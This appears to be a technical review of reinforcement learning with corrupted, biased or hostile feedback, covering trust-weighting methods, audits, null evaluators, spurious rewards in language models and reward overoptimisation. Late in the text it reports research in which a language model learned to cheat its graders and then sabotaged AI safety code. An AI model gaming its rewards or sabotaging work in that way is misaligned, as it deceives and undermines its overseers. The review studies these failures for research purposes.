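Ghasemi and Crowley claim, based on simulations they published in February 2026, that their agent falls back to a random policy when every evaluator is biased. In their main tests, 80% of the evaluators were biased, and the agent used audits to find the truthful minority and learn its tasks. If they are right about what happens when every evaluator is biased, an agent can fall back without being told that all its evaluators are corrupt. However, the algorithm they published would probably keep maximising the corrupted feedback in that case.

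### Trust weights and audits

Ghasemi and Crowley's method, Epistemic Source Alignment (ESA), gives each evaluator a trust weight, and the agent learns from the weighted average of their scores. All the weights start equal. On about one step in ten, the agent receives an audit, which Ghasemi and Crowley call an axiom. It compares the audit with each evaluator's score for that step, and the size of the difference is the evaluator's loss. The agent multiplies each weight by exp(−η × loss), where the learning rate η controls how quickly trust changes, and then divides all the weights by their sum so that they add up to 1 again.

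Suppose eight biased evaluators have a loss of 1 at every audit, two truthful ones have a loss of 0, and η is 0.5. The biased evaluators' share of the weight falls from 80% to 47% after three audits and to about 0.02% after twenty, so the agent soon learns almost entirely from the two truthful ones.

Ghasemi and Crowley prove a general version of this. If the biased evaluators' average loss is at least γ higher than the truthful evaluators', each audit multiplies the ratio of biased to truthful weight by at most exp(−ηγ). The size of the biased majority therefore matters little. In the example, raising it from 80% to 98% would delay the agent by only about five audits.

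A biased evaluator might try to keep its influence by moving its scores closer to the truth. If truthful evaluators differ from the audits by σ on average, a biased one can match their loss only if its scores are within 2σ of the truth on average. In a simulation where biased evaluators adapted this way, their bias fell to almost zero. But if there are no truthful evaluators to compete with, a biased one only has to do as well as the other biased ones to keep its influence.

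### Results with a truthful minority

The first simulation uses a 10 by 10 grid. The goal is worth 20, each of four lava cells is worth −50, and a step onto any other cell is worth −0.1. One of those ordinary cells holds "candy". The biased evaluators score the candy at 10 and lava at −1. When the agent steps into lava, an audit gives the true value of −50, so each biased evaluator has a loss of 49. With η at 0.5, one such audit divides its weight relative to a truthful evaluator by about 40 billion.

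Agents that used the mean or median of all the scores learned to seek the candy. The ESA agent learned to avoid the lava and reach the goal. The audits cover only lava, but they also correct the score for candy because the same evaluators are wrong about both. They would not lower the weight of an evaluator that was right about lava but wrong about candy.

The second simulation uses the hopping robot, and eight of its ten evaluators are "lazy". The averaging agent learned to stand still, while the ESA agent reached a speed above 2.0, about the same as an agent trained on the true reward. The paper describes the audit as a check that effort produces forward movement, but its list of settings gives the true reward itself as the audit signal. If the list is correct, the ESA agent saw the true reward on about 5,000 of its 50,000 steps.

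The third simulation is a multi-armed bandit, in which an agent repeatedly chooses one of several actions and its choices do not change the situation. With 80% of the evaluators biased, the ESA agent's regret grew more and more slowly. Regret grew at a constant rate for the averaging agent and for an agent using Dawid–Skene, a 1979 method that estimates each evaluator's reliability from its agreement with the others. Dawid–Skene worked well when 20% of the evaluators were biased but failed when most were. An agent that imitated the majority earned an average reward of about 0.94, compared with 2.13 for the ESA agent.

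ESA also did nearly as well as the other methods when every evaluator was truthful. Noisier audits worsened its performance, but its regret still grew more and more slowly when the noise had a standard deviation of 2. These results are good for an agent with a truthful minority and accurate audits, but they do not show how ESA performs when every evaluator is corrupt.

### The test with no truthful evaluators

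Ghasemi and Crowley ran the bandit with ten arms and ten biased evaluators for 5,000 steps and repeated it with 20 random seeds. They report that all the trust weights approached zero and that ESA converged to "the naive baseline (random policy)" instead of the corrupted optimum.

The weights in their pseudocode cannot all approach zero because the agent rescales them to add up to 1 after every audit. Suppose all ten evaluators have a loss of 1 and η is 0.5. Twenty audits without rescaling would reduce each weight to about 0.00005 of its starting value, but with rescaling each weight is still 0.1. The agent therefore maximises the plain average of ten corrupt scores, just as it would have without any audits.

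The same thing would happen on the grid. If all ten evaluators scored lava at −1, an audit would shrink all their weights by the same enormous factor, and rescaling would restore them. The agent would then keep seeking the candy.

If some evaluators are less wrong than others, the agent moves its trust to them. If nine evaluators have a loss of 1 on each audit and a tenth has a loss of 0.8, the tenth has about 86% of the weight after forty audits. This may help, but a smaller loss does not guarantee a better ranking of the arms. For example, an evaluator that adds 0.6 to every true score ranks the arms perfectly and has a loss of 0.6. If true scores lie between 0 and 1, an evaluator that always reports 0.5 has a loss of at most 0.5, so it gets more weight despite giving no information about the arms.

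The convergence proof does not cover this test either, because it tracks the ratio of the weight on biased evaluators to the weight on truthful ones. That ratio is undefined when there are no truthful evaluators.

The discrepancy may come partly from the term "naive baseline", which elsewhere in the paper means the agent that averages all the feedback. If it means the same here, ESA did converge to the naive baseline, but that baseline maximises the corrupted reward rather than following a random policy.

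The experiment's code may also differ from the pseudocode. If it leaves out the rescaling, new scores for every arm shrink towards zero, and the agent chooses among the arms almost evenly, as Ghasemi and Crowley report. But the agent would then eventually ignore truthful evaluators too, because noise gives them a small loss at each audit. With an average loss of 0.1, 500 audits would reduce a truthful evaluator's weight to about 10⁻¹¹ of its starting value.

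It is also possible that the corrupt scores didn't favour any arm. An agent that maximised them would then spread its choices widely, but so would an ordinary averaging agent, and the spread could not be credited to ESA.

Either the code or a count of the agent's choices would settle the question. A random policy would choose each arm about 500 times, whereas a maximiser that estimated one arm to be clearly best would choose it much more often than the rest. Ghasemi and Crowley's later paper, discussed below, does not repeat the test. The original claim is in supplementary material that reviewers may not have checked, and RLJ (2026), the pre-proceedings of that year's Reinforcement Learning Conference, does not list the paper.

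### Adding a null evaluator

Designers could let the agent distrust all the evaluators by adding a null evaluator, which has the same fixed loss at every audit and represents the option of ignoring all feedback. Ghasemi and Crowley do not test this, but its effect on the weights is easy to calculate.

Suppose the null evaluator has a loss of 0.5, the ten real evaluators each have a loss of 1, and η is 0.5. Each audit then multiplies a real evaluator's weight by exp(−0.25) relative to the null evaluator's.

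| Audits | Real evaluators' total weight, without a null evaluator | Real evaluators' total weight, with one | Null evaluator's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 91% | 9% |
| 10 | 100% | 45% | 55% |
| 20 | 100% | 6% | 94% |
| 40 | 100% | 0.05% | 99.95% |

The null evaluator's weight must trigger a switch to the baseline policy. If the null evaluator only contributed a score of 0 to the average, the corrupt scores would be about 2,000 times smaller after forty audits, but they would still rank the arms in the same order, so an agent that always chose the highest average would pick the corrupted optimum. The agent could instead follow the baseline with a probability equal to the null evaluator's weight, or switch completely once that weight passes 90%.

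Designers also have to choose the fixed loss, and to choose it well they need to know roughly how large honest evaluators' errors are. If it is too low, the agent ignores evaluators who are honest but noisy, and if it is too high, the agent keeps listening to corrupt ones. With a fixed loss of 0.5, an honest evaluator with an average loss of 0.2 would have about 400 times the null evaluator's weight after forty audits.

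The agent may also be slow to return to its feedback after a fault is repaired. An evaluator that had an excess loss of 0.5 on each of 1,000 audits and then became honest, with a loss of 0.2, would need nearly 1,700 more audits to catch up with the null evaluator. If no evaluator's weight could fall below a thousandth of the null evaluator's, the repaired evaluator would need only about 46.

*Asymptotically and Minimax Optimal Regret Bounds for Multi-Armed Bandits with Abstention* (2024) studies a related choice. The agent picks an arm but can decline its uncertain reward, for example to avoid risk in a clinical trial. In one version, it receives a fixed reward when it declines. The paper shows how to adapt any algorithm with the best possible regret guarantees for ordinary bandits so that it keeps those guarantees when the agent can abstain.

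That agent still observes the reward it declined, so it can learn which arms are worth less than the fixed reward, provided those observations are accurate. If an arm is worth 0.1 but its corrupt readings average 0.9, and the fixed reward is 0.5, the agent will learn to accept the arm's reward.

### Random action on the grid

Even if ESA switched to a random policy, that policy would be a poor fallback on Ghasemi and Crowley's grid. They do not report its score there, but the published cell values are enough for a rough estimate.

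Suppose lava does not end the episode and a random walk visits the 99 cells other than the goal equally often. Four of them carry a penalty of 50 and the other 95 a penalty of 0.1, so the average penalty is (4 × 50 + 95 × 0.1)/99, or about 2.1 per step. If the candy gives its false reward on every visit, an agent that maximises the corrupted reward moves back and forth between the candy and a neighbouring cell, and its true penalty is 0.1 per step. The random policy's average penalty is therefore about 21 times as large.

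If the goal is counted as one more cell that the walk visits as often as the others, the average loss falls only to about 1.9. If lava ends the episode, the comparison depends on how often the walk reaches lava before the goal. A single step into lava still loses as much as 500 steps around the candy.

A better baseline would avoid the lava, for example by moving back and forth between two cells near the edge. This loses 0.1 per step, the same as circling the candy. Falling back to it gains nothing in this grid because the corrupted optimum is useless but harmless. If the evaluators had praised the lava instead of the candy, the maximiser would have headed for the lava, and either baseline would have been much better.

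### Trust that depends on the situation

An evaluator that tells the truth about some things and not others is hard to describe with one trust weight. Ghasemi and Crowley address this in *Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* with an algorithm called CESA-LinUCB. For each evaluator, the agent learns a model that predicts a trust score between 0 and 1 from a description of the situation. The agent updates the model using audits that show whether the evaluator was right.

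The test has ten evaluators and five possible actions. Two evaluators are honest, three are truthful in half the situations and invert the reward in the other half, and five give every action a score of about 1. The agent's total regret levelled off at around 100, while regret kept rising at a steady rate for agents that used the mean or median score. The trust models did not converge when fewer than about 1% of steps were audited. Performance improved steeply as the audit rate rose from there to about 5%, and changed little at higher rates.

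This test is less hostile than "80% adversarial" suggests. If R is the true reward and inverting means reporting 1 − R, then when everyone but the five flatterers is truthful, the average score is 0.5 + 0.5R, which ranks the actions correctly. In the other situations it is 0.8 − 0.1R, which ranks them in reverse. The mean therefore misleads the agent in only half of situations. Two honest evaluators are also always present.

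Unlike the weights in ESA, the trust scores can all approach zero, but their effect depends on how the agent uses them. For each action, the agent keeps running totals of trust and of the evaluators' trust-weighted scores, and divides the second by the first to estimate the reward (the full method does this with several features of the situation at once). In the first version, the agent rescaled trust to add up to 1 when it totalled the evaluators' scores but not when it totalled the trust. If ten evaluators each had a trust score of 0.001 and reported 1, the agent would add 1 to the total score and 0.01 to the total trust. Its estimate would climb towards 100, so the low trust scores would inflate the corrupt feedback a hundredfold.

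The later version uses the unscaled trust in both places, so the estimate stays near 1, which is still the corrupt score. The agent's total trust starts at a small constant, which pulls the estimate towards 0, but even slight trust eventually outweighs it, and early feedback can do so much sooner. Suppose the constant is 1 and each of the ten evaluators has a trust score of 0.5 for the first twenty rounds. These rounds add 100 to both the trust-weighted score and the total trust, so the estimate is already 100/101, or about 0.99. If all trust then collapses, the totals hardly change and the agent keeps its corrupted preference.

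Designers could store the old scores and reweight them whenever the trust models change. They would still need a rule that switches the agent to a baseline when total trust is low, because CESA-LinUCB always chooses an action using its estimates and a bonus for uncertainty.

Ghasemi and Crowley show that wrongly trusting an evaluator is worse than wrongly distrusting one. False trust leaves a lasting error in the estimate, so regret keeps growing at a steady rate, whereas false distrust only discards data. If the agent keeps a share ρ of the total trust, its regret bound is multiplied by 1/√ρ, which is 10 when ρ is 1%. This supports a cautious threshold for trust as long as some honest evaluators remain. As ρ approaches zero, the bound becomes too large to guarantee anything.

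### Trust without audits

Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Trust Experience*, propose a monitor–trust–regulator framework in which an agent judges its feedback without audits. A monitor measures how much the agent's policy shifts, how consistently the agent prefers the same action, and how much its uncertainty varies. The agent uses these measurements to sort its recent experiences into a stable and an unstable group. Its trust in an experience is the estimated probability that the experience belongs to the stable group, and a regulator reduces the influence of experiences with low trust.

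In the main test, a simulated running robot received a random reward in place of the true one 30% of the time. Over five runs, agents with the monitor earned 854 on average, against 805 for ordinary agents. The standard deviations were 103 and 137, so this difference could easily be due to chance. The worst result improved more, from 383 to 634. When the random rewards appeared only in certain states, agents with the monitor averaged 1,914, against 1,054 for ordinary agents.

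Most of the rewards in these tests were sound, but in another test Zhang and colleagues inverted every reward for the first 30% of training. Trust fell during that period and recovered once the rewards were correct. The drop looks like a response to total corruption, but policies also change a lot early in normal training, which could lower trust by itself. Comparing the result with the early trust of an agent that received only correct rewards would help to separate the two explanations.

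The monitor cannot distinguish between two worlds that produce the same readings, because it calculates everything from what the agent observes and does. It can detect feedback that disrupts learning, but consistently false feedback, such as the perfect score in the shower, may look trustworthy. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that the method works against an adversary that adapts to it.

Another of their experiments shows that learning from bad feedback can look smooth. They trained an image classifier on digits and mislabelled every 3 as an 8 and every 5 as a 6 for the first 6,000 of 20,000 steps. The classifier quickly became more certain of its answers while the labels were wrong. It reached about 98% accuracy after the labels were corrected. Its uncertainty distinguished the two periods fairly well (a score of 0.81, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but uncertainty normally falls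 during training.

Under sustained corruption, the running robot's trust settled at a low level instead of falling to zero. Zhang and colleagues value this because the agent can recover when the feedback improves. But if all the feedback is corrupt in the same direction, reducing its influence by the same amount everywhere only slows the agent's progress towards the corrupted optimum. Some optimisers, such as the widely used Adam, rescale updates automatically, which can cancel much of that slowdown.

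### Reversing hostile feedback

Ignoring a consistently hostile evaluator wastes information, since its preferences are useful once reversed. Hosseini, Abdolali and colleagues (2026), in *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip*, let trust be negative. Their agent learns from people who compare two attempts at a task. The probability that evaluator k prefers attempt i to attempt j is

σ(α_k × (R_i − R_j)),

where R is the reward the agent has learned for each attempt, α_k is its trust in the evaluator, and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. If i is better by 2, an evaluator with a trust of 1 prefers it 88% of the time. With a trust of 0 the evaluator chooses at random, and with a trust of −1 it prefers i only 12% of the time.

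The agent learns the rewards and the trust values together. This creates an ambiguity, because reversing the sign of every reward and every trust value leaves all the probabilities unchanged. For example, three honest evaluators and one hostile one produce the same comparisons as three hostile evaluators and one honest one would if good and bad were swapped.

Hosseini and colleagues resolve the ambiguity by assuming that honest evaluators outnumber hostile ones. At the start, the agent trusts all evaluators equally and has no preference between attempts, so the majority determines the direction in which it first learns. The table shows how often the agent learned the correct direction in 200 simulated runs, compared with a version that started with large random rewards.

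| Evaluators | Equal trust, no initial preference | Large random initial rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 3 reliable, 1 random | 100% | 18% |
| 3 reliable, 1 hostile | 100% | 36% |
| 1 reliable, 3 hostile | 0% | 62.5% |

With ten evaluators, the method was correct about 99% of the time when reliable evaluators outnumbered hostile ones, and close to chance when the numbers were equal. If all the evaluators were hostile, it would probably learn the reversed reward and treat them all as reliable. Initialising the rewards randomly does not solve this, because the results are unreliable even when most evaluators are honest.

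The method also has a version of ESA's normalisation problem. The agent divides every trust value by the largest absolute value, so at least one evaluator always has a trust of 1 or −1. If ten people click at random and the largest raw trust value is 0.01, the agent scales it up to 1 and learns from the noise. A null evaluator would need to be included in this calculation too.

Audits would help more here than in many other settings. If the agent has learned the right ranking except for its direction, one trusted comparison is enough to correct it. With three independent audits that are each right 90% of the time, the majority is right about 97% of the time. The agent could then learn the whole task from hostile evaluators, which is much better than falling back to the baseline policy.

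Reversing corrupt evaluators' answers works only if they invert their preferences consistently. In one test, a hostile evaluator inverted its answers on a random quarter or half of comparisons. The agent learned to give that evaluator little weight instead of reversing its answers.

### Learning from the audits

An agent with audits can also ignore the evaluators and learn from the audits directly. In the ESA bandit, about 500 of the 5,000 steps include an audit, and in the theory each audit is the true reward plus noise. If the agent tries the ten arms equally often, it gets about fifty audits of each. Even if the noise has a standard deviation of 2, the average for each arm has a standard error of only about 0.28. The agent could therefore find a good arm without any truthful evaluators, if the arms' true rewards differ enough. Acting randomly and maximising the corrupted reward would both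 be poor choices in comparison.

All the evaluators in this test are corrupt, but the audits still track the true reward, so not all of the agent's feedback is corrupt. An agent with a null evaluator could use a policy learned from audits as its baseline. It would follow the evaluators while their scores agreed with the audits and return to that baseline when they did not.

*Learning When to Trust in Contextual Social Bandits* compares CESA-LinUCB with an audit-only agent for this reason. Both agents have the same audits, so any difference in performance must come from the evaluators' feedback. The paper's discussion of its results does not report how well the audit-only agent did, so it is unclear how much of the benefit comes from modelling trust.

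Audits are not always enough to learn a task. On the grid, they could teach the agent to avoid lava but could not teach it where to find the goal. With 1,000 arms, 500 audits could not cover every arm. In such cases the agent needs some trustworthy evaluators, or a baseline that its designers chose in advance.

All of this depends on accurate audits, and Ghasemi and Crowley's guarantees do not cover corrupt ones. If the audits were corrupt, ESA would give most weight to the evaluators that shared the audits' errors. A null evaluator could make matters worse, because it would gain weight whenever honest evaluators disagreed strongly with the audits. The agent would then fall back even though its feedback was sound.

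## Experiments that train agents on wrong rewards

Ghasemi and Crowley designed their agents to cope with bad feedback. Other researchers have trained ordinary learning algorithms, which treat every reward as correct, on rewards the researchers knew were wrong. Some of these agents did better than a baseline that imitated past behaviour. Others did much worse, and one language model that learned to cheat its graders began to misbehave in other tasks.

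### Offline agents with false rewards

In *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Misra and colleagues (2023) replaced the rewards in records of simulated robots, then trained agents on the altered records. One version set every reward to 0, another used random numbers between 0 and 1, and a third reversed the sign of every true reward. The agents learned offline, so they could not try out actions themselves.

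The hopper is a one-legged robot that must move forward as fast as possible without falling. The half-cheetah, another robot, must also run, but its episodes never end early. The table shows the scores of ATAC, one of the five algorithms in the study. A score of 100 is roughly expert performance, and the imitation column shows the scores of an agent that copied the recorded actions and ignored the rewards.

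| Source of the records | Average score in the records | Imitation | True reward | Zero reward | Random reward | Reversed reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, one mediocre policy | 44 | 53 | 85 | 94 | 92 | 92 |
| Hopper, many policies | 15 | 27 | 102 | 66 | 77 | 48 |
| Hopper, random policy | 1 | 4 | 6 | 23 | 18 | 31 |
| Half-cheetah, a mediocre and an expert policy | 64 | 68 | 92 | 46 | 45 | 41 |

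Maximising the corrupt reward would have been much better than imitating the records in all three hopper cases, but clearly worse in the half-cheetah case.

The hopper results come from pessimism. If the records don't show what follows an action, a pessimistic algorithm assumes that the outcome is bad. Li and colleagues prove that such an algorithm in effect maximises the observed reward under the constraint that it stays, in the long run, among the situations and actions in the records. They call this tendency a survival instinct.

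A hopper's record stops when it falls, so everything after a fall is unknown. Suppose the worst recorded reward is −1 and each reward counts for 1% less than the last. A reward of −1 at every step forever would add up to −100. ATAC's settings allow estimated values as low as −200, so a sufficiently pessimistic agent prefers an endless run of bad rewards to an unrecorded future. In the mediocre policy's records, the hoppers that stay up longest also score highest, so an agent that only avoids the unknown does the task well. The ATAC agent's episodes lasted almost the full 1,000 steps with each false reward, against an average of 457 in the records. An imitator, which copies each action about as often as it appears in the records, including actions that soon lead to a fall, lasted 541 steps.

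The half-cheetah cannot fall, and all its recorded episodes have the same length, so it can run slowly or quickly and still stay within the records. The reversed reward favours running slowly. Records from many hopper policies cause a milder form of this problem because they contain many ways to stay upright. Li and colleagues conclude that a pessimistic offline agent needs either an accurate reward or records with a "positive bias". Records have this bias if any policy that stays within them and does well on the false reward is also nearly optimal on the true one. Larger and more varied records can make the agent more sensitive to a bad reward.

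Pessimism also has to be strong enough for an agent to do well despite false rewards. The widely used algorithm CQL scored 81 with the true reward and between 1 and 15 with the false ones when it was trained on data from a mediocre policy controlling a two-legged walker.

The table is slightly too favourable to false rewards. Li and colleagues removed the recorded falls when they trained agents on false rewards but kept them when they trained on the true reward. When they removed the falls for the true reward as well, the score of the agent trained on the random policy's records rose from 6 to 19, about the same as with zero or random rewards. They also chose the degree of pessimism separately for each dataset and reward by comparing true scores in trial runs. Designers facing total corruption could still recognise a fall, but they couldn't choose the degree of pessimism this way because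 they would have no true scores.

In fifteen tasks with a robot arm, the bias came from how the researchers ended the recordings. They marked a successful attempt as finished, which the algorithm treats as staying at the goal forever, while failed attempts ran out of time after 500 steps. With reversed rewards, ATAC inserted a peg in 92% of attempts, compared with 58% for imitation. But with zero rewards, it opened a drawer in 35% of attempts, compared with 88% for imitation. The original environment doesn't mark success, so its recordings generally lack this bias.

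Li and colleagues also argue that offline agents are safe by nature if their records contain only safe states. To test this, they removed every harmful step from sixteen datasets and trained ATAC on the remaining steps and their ordinary rewards. The agent stayed within the benchmark's limit on harm in nine of the sixteen. Algorithms built for safety did comparably well, but this is a weak guarantee for a fallback. Some of the failures may come from the difficulty of finding a policy that stays within the records, which the theory leaves out. The survival instinct can also preserve flaws in the records, such as a social prejudice, that new rewards may not remove.

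Shin, Dragan and Brown had already found that offline agents could learn well from zero or random rewards, as Li and colleagues acknowledge in their 2023 study. That study explained why, and also tested reversed rewards. Its results depend on pessimism about missing data, so they don't apply to an agent that explores freely, such as the cleaning robot that discovers the faulty sensor in the shower.

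### Language models with random rewards

A language model does explore during reinforcement learning, because it learns from answers it generates itself. In the usual method for mathematics, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, it receives a reward of 1 when its final answer matches the known solution and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced that reward with progressively worse ones. The table gives the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model from Alibaba, on MATH-500, a standard set of 500 problems. The model scored 49.4% before this training.

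| Reward | Answers that received 1 | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | Right answers | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | A common answer that was wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Half of all answers, chosen by chance | 21.4 |
| Format | Any answer placed in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards thus produced almost three-quarters of the gain from correct ones. By contrast, Meta's Llama models and the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo2 models mostly showed no improvement or got worse with random and incorrect rewards. Models that had already gone through reinforcement learning gained little from nearly any reward.

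The gains also depended on the test. On the 2024 edition of AIME, a harder mathematics competition, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 15.3 points with correct rewards and 10.2 with random ones. On the 2025 edition, whose questions are newer than the training data of all the models, correct rewards were clearly better, and the other rewards changed the score by −0.4 to 4.5 points.

Some of the gains may also reflect a low starting score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu list *Spurious Rewards* among papers whose reported starting scores differ from official or standardised ones. Shao and colleagues themselves found that the model is very sensitive to its prompt and that even an irrelevant prompt sometimes raised its starting score. A low starting score would inflate the gain from every reward, but it wouldn't explain why random rewards brought the model to about 71% when correct ones brought it to about 79%.

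### Why random rewards can raise scores

Shao and colleagues first suggested that the training brought out skills the model already had. Qwen2.5-Math-7B often writes Python code as part of its reasoning, although it cannot run the code. Its answers were correct 60.9% of the time when they contained code and 28.0% of the time when they did not. During training on false rewards, the share of answers with code rose from 65% to around 90% or more.

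Writing code more often cannot be the whole explanation. If accuracy with code and accuracy without it had both stayed the same, writing code every time would have raised the total only to 60.9%, well short of 71%. Nor do all models shift towards code. According to *Mirage or Method?* (2025), Shao and colleagues attributed most of the improvement in the general-purpose Qwen2.5 model to a shift away from code and towards ordinary language.

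A random reward contains no information about which habits are useful, so something else must reinforce them. The ICML 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* attributes this to clipping, a feature of the training algorithm GRPO. GRPO generates several answers to each question and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. With random rewards, the upward and downward pushes on an answer's probability should cancel on average. But clipping removes further pushes once the probability of an output has changed by more than a set proportion.

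Suppose the clipping limit is a 20% change in a word's probability. A probability of 0.9 can rise by at most 11%, so clipping never blocks updates that increase it, but it does block further decreases once the probability is below 0.72. The increases and decreases then no longer cancel, and the model drifts towards what it already tended to write.

*Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) similarly describes clipped training on random rewards as mainly changing the model's entropy, the spread of its possible outputs. Less spread helps a model whose most likely answer is right. For example, a model that answers a question correctly 60% of the time will reach 100% on that question if it learns to always give its most likely answer. If its most likely answer is wrong, the same change reduces its accuracy on the question to 0%.

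Other researchers suspect that the model's training data included the test problems. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on unreliable graders, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could complete the text of 54.6% of the MATH-500 problems when given the first 60% of each, while Llama3.1-8B could do so for only 3.8%. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that false rewards switch the model from general reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

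*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) tested this idea on randomly generated arithmetic problems that no model could have memorised. Correct rewards improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B steadily. Random and incorrect rewards left it near its starting level, with at most small and unstable gains. Inverting the reward made performance collapse quickly. An inverted reward is worse than the "incorrect" one in the table above, which favours one common wrong answer to each question and may still encourage sensible working.

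*Exploration vs Exploitation* replies that researchers have found such contamination only in test sets like MATH-500, not in the training problems. That is a poor defence of the MATH-500 gains, since training on unfamiliar problems could still make a model better at recalling familiar ones. However, contamination doesn't easily explain all the results from other model families. *Mirage or Method?* found that false rewards also helped a Llama model, but only on two kinds of logic puzzle.

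*Probe with Participation Trophies*, an October 2026 study of OLMo-2, supports the view that the starting model matters. Two versions of the model learned from the same answers and the same random rewards, but one changed more than the other. The study also replaced the questions with strings of random tokens, and training then had very different results depending on whether the prompt included an instruction to solve a mathematics problem. According to the paper, a prompt can elicit useful behaviour even when the question is meaningless, and some random updates then reinforce that behaviour.

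*Checking the Checkers* considers the question open, because the studies used different prompts, clipping and models. It also cites work that finds the clipping bias too small to matter and attributes the gains to the strength of the starting model. The explanations are partly compatible, since training could strengthen whatever a model already tends to do, whether that is sound reasoning or recalling test answers. None of this makes maximising the reward a dependable choice for an agent whose feedback is pure noise. On the arithmetic problems, where memory could not help, falling back to the untrained model would have worked about as well and taken no extra compute.

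### When a learned reward stops tracking the true one

In practice, rewards are seldom random from the start. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, studied rewards that are useful at first and mislead later. They used a large reward model in place of human judges and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained smaller reward models on its judgments, then trained language models on the smaller models' scores.

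The observed reward kept rising with training, while the true reward rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and its starting point. With reinforcement learning, the gain in true reward roughly followed

d × (α − β ln d),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = exp(α/β − 1) and returns to zero at a distance e times as great, or about 2.7 times. With α = 3 and β = 1, for example, the peak is at a distance of about 7.4 and the whole gain is gone by about 20. Larger reward models and more training data for them allowed higher gains.

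This curve would help designers decide when to stop, but they can draw it only if they can measure the true reward. A penalty on KL divergence acted much like stopping early and did not let a policy gain more true reward at a given distance from its starting point.

More recent work on automatic graders suggests that whether a model finds an error in the reward also depends on its abilities. *Checking the Checkers* notes that a policy cannot exploit a flaw if it is too weak to produce the output that triggers the flaw. Llama-3.1-8B resisted exploiting its grader even after researchers primed it to do so, unlike Qwen models of similar size. A flawed reward that was harmless with one model may therefore do damage with a more capable one.

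### Misbehaviour that spreads from exploiting graders

Training an agent on a wrong reward may do harm beyond losing reward on the training task. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a language model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments they knew were vulnerable to such cheating. The model learned to get full reward without doing the work.

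Around the time the model learned to cheat, its behaviour also worsened on tests unrelated to earning that reward. In one, the researchers asked it to work on code for AI safety research, and it tried to sabotage the code about 12% of the time. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in conversation, but it still misbehaved in some tasks where it acted as an agent.

The researchers reduced the spread of misbehaviour by telling the model during training that exploiting the grader was acceptable. The model still cheated, but it misbehaved 75–90% less elsewhere. The same reward errors can therefore have quite different effects depending on how the task describes the behaviour they encourage.

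The researchers taught the model about the exploits and chose environments that allowed them, so the study doesn't measure how often this happens by accident. But it is evidence against a common argument for maximising a doubtful reward, that the worst outcome is poor performance on one task. If the faulty reward reinforces deception, the damage can extend to tasks where the feedback is sound.

### Correcting an evaluator with known errors

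Designers who know something about an evaluator's errors may be able to keep using it. Sumyk and Kosovan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation*, trained agents that operate desktop software. A vision-language model looked at the final screenshot and judged whether the agent had completed its task. The researchers estimated how often this evaluator was wrong, using tasks with true labels, and corrected its verdict r̃ to

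(r̃ − e₋)/(1 − e₊ − e₋),

where e₋ is the probability that it accepts a failure and e₊ the probability that it rejects a success. With e₋ = 0.1 and e₊ = 0.2, an acceptance counts as about 1.29 and a rejection as about −0.14. A failed attempt then averages 0 and a successful one averages 1.

Across three operating systems, training on the corrected reward raised success rates by an average of 12.6 percentage points over the untrained agent, while training on the raw reward raised them by 7.5. Even uncorrected feedback was therefore better than no training. On macOS, the corrected reward raised success from 8.4% to 20.3%. Sumyk and Kosovan consider false acceptances more harmful than false rejections because they reinforce failure, whereas false rejections mainly slow learning.

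The reason for the improvement is less clear. If the error rates are the same for every attempt, a policy that succeeds more often also gets more raw reward on average. The correction then changes the size of the rewards and the penalty for failure, but it does not change which policy is best, leaving aside differences in episode length. Errors that depend on how the agent behaves could change the best policy, but a correction that uses a single pair of error rates cannot fix them.

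The formula also requires e₊ + e₋ to be below 1, which means the evaluator must do better than chance. If the sum is exactly 1, the verdicts contain no information and the formula divides by zero. Under total corruption, the agent would also lack the true labels that Sumyk and Kosovan used for calibration.

In *The Distributional Reward Critic Framework for Reinforcement Learning Under Perturbed Rewards*, Chen, Zhu and Perrault (2025) try to do without such labels. Their agent divides the reward scale into intervals and learns which interval is the most likely reading for each situation and action. It then moves each observed reward to that interval. Suppose an excellent action is worth 0.9, but 40% of its readings are 0, while a fair action always reads 0.6. The excellent action's readings average only 0.54, so an ordinary agent would choose the fair one. The excellent action's most common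 reading is still 0.9, so an agent using the corrected rewards would choose it.

In 44 of 48 simulated settings, this method had the best result or came within 5% of it, compared with 11 for the best existing method. But this method works only where the true value is the most common reading. For example, if a broken sensor in the shower always reads 1, the agent learns that the shower is worth 1.

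### Replacing a corrupt reward with a fixed rule

An agent can also do without a reward in the part of its work where the reward is unreliable. *The Fly That Stopped* (Moutesidis, 2026) describes an automated security tester that must decide what to try next within a limited number of steps. The programs that scheduled its steps learned from a reward that turned out to be wrong in several ways.

In one case, two versions of the agent repeated the same useless step, but one received a total reward of 44.4 and the other −8.1 because of a gap in how the system recorded the step. The system's own protective slowdown could also look like a failure of the target, and a language model's annotations of results sometimes contradicted the recorded evidence. All of these faults came from the agent's own software, not from an attack.

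The replacement is a fixed rule that makes a step less attractive if similar steps have recently failed or found nothing. The effect fades over time, and the rule never learns from a reward. Moutesidis compared it with two reward-driven schedulers and two that did not adapt. Early tests seemed to show a sixfold advantage for the adaptive schedulers on one target, but most of this came from differences in how the schedulers handled steps that always failed.

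After Moutesidis removed those faults, the reward-free rule and both reward-driven schedulers tied on the amount of evidence collected in all 15 matched comparisons. None of the schedulers reached the agent's main objective in the three larger rounds of tests, so these tests could not show which was best at reaching it.

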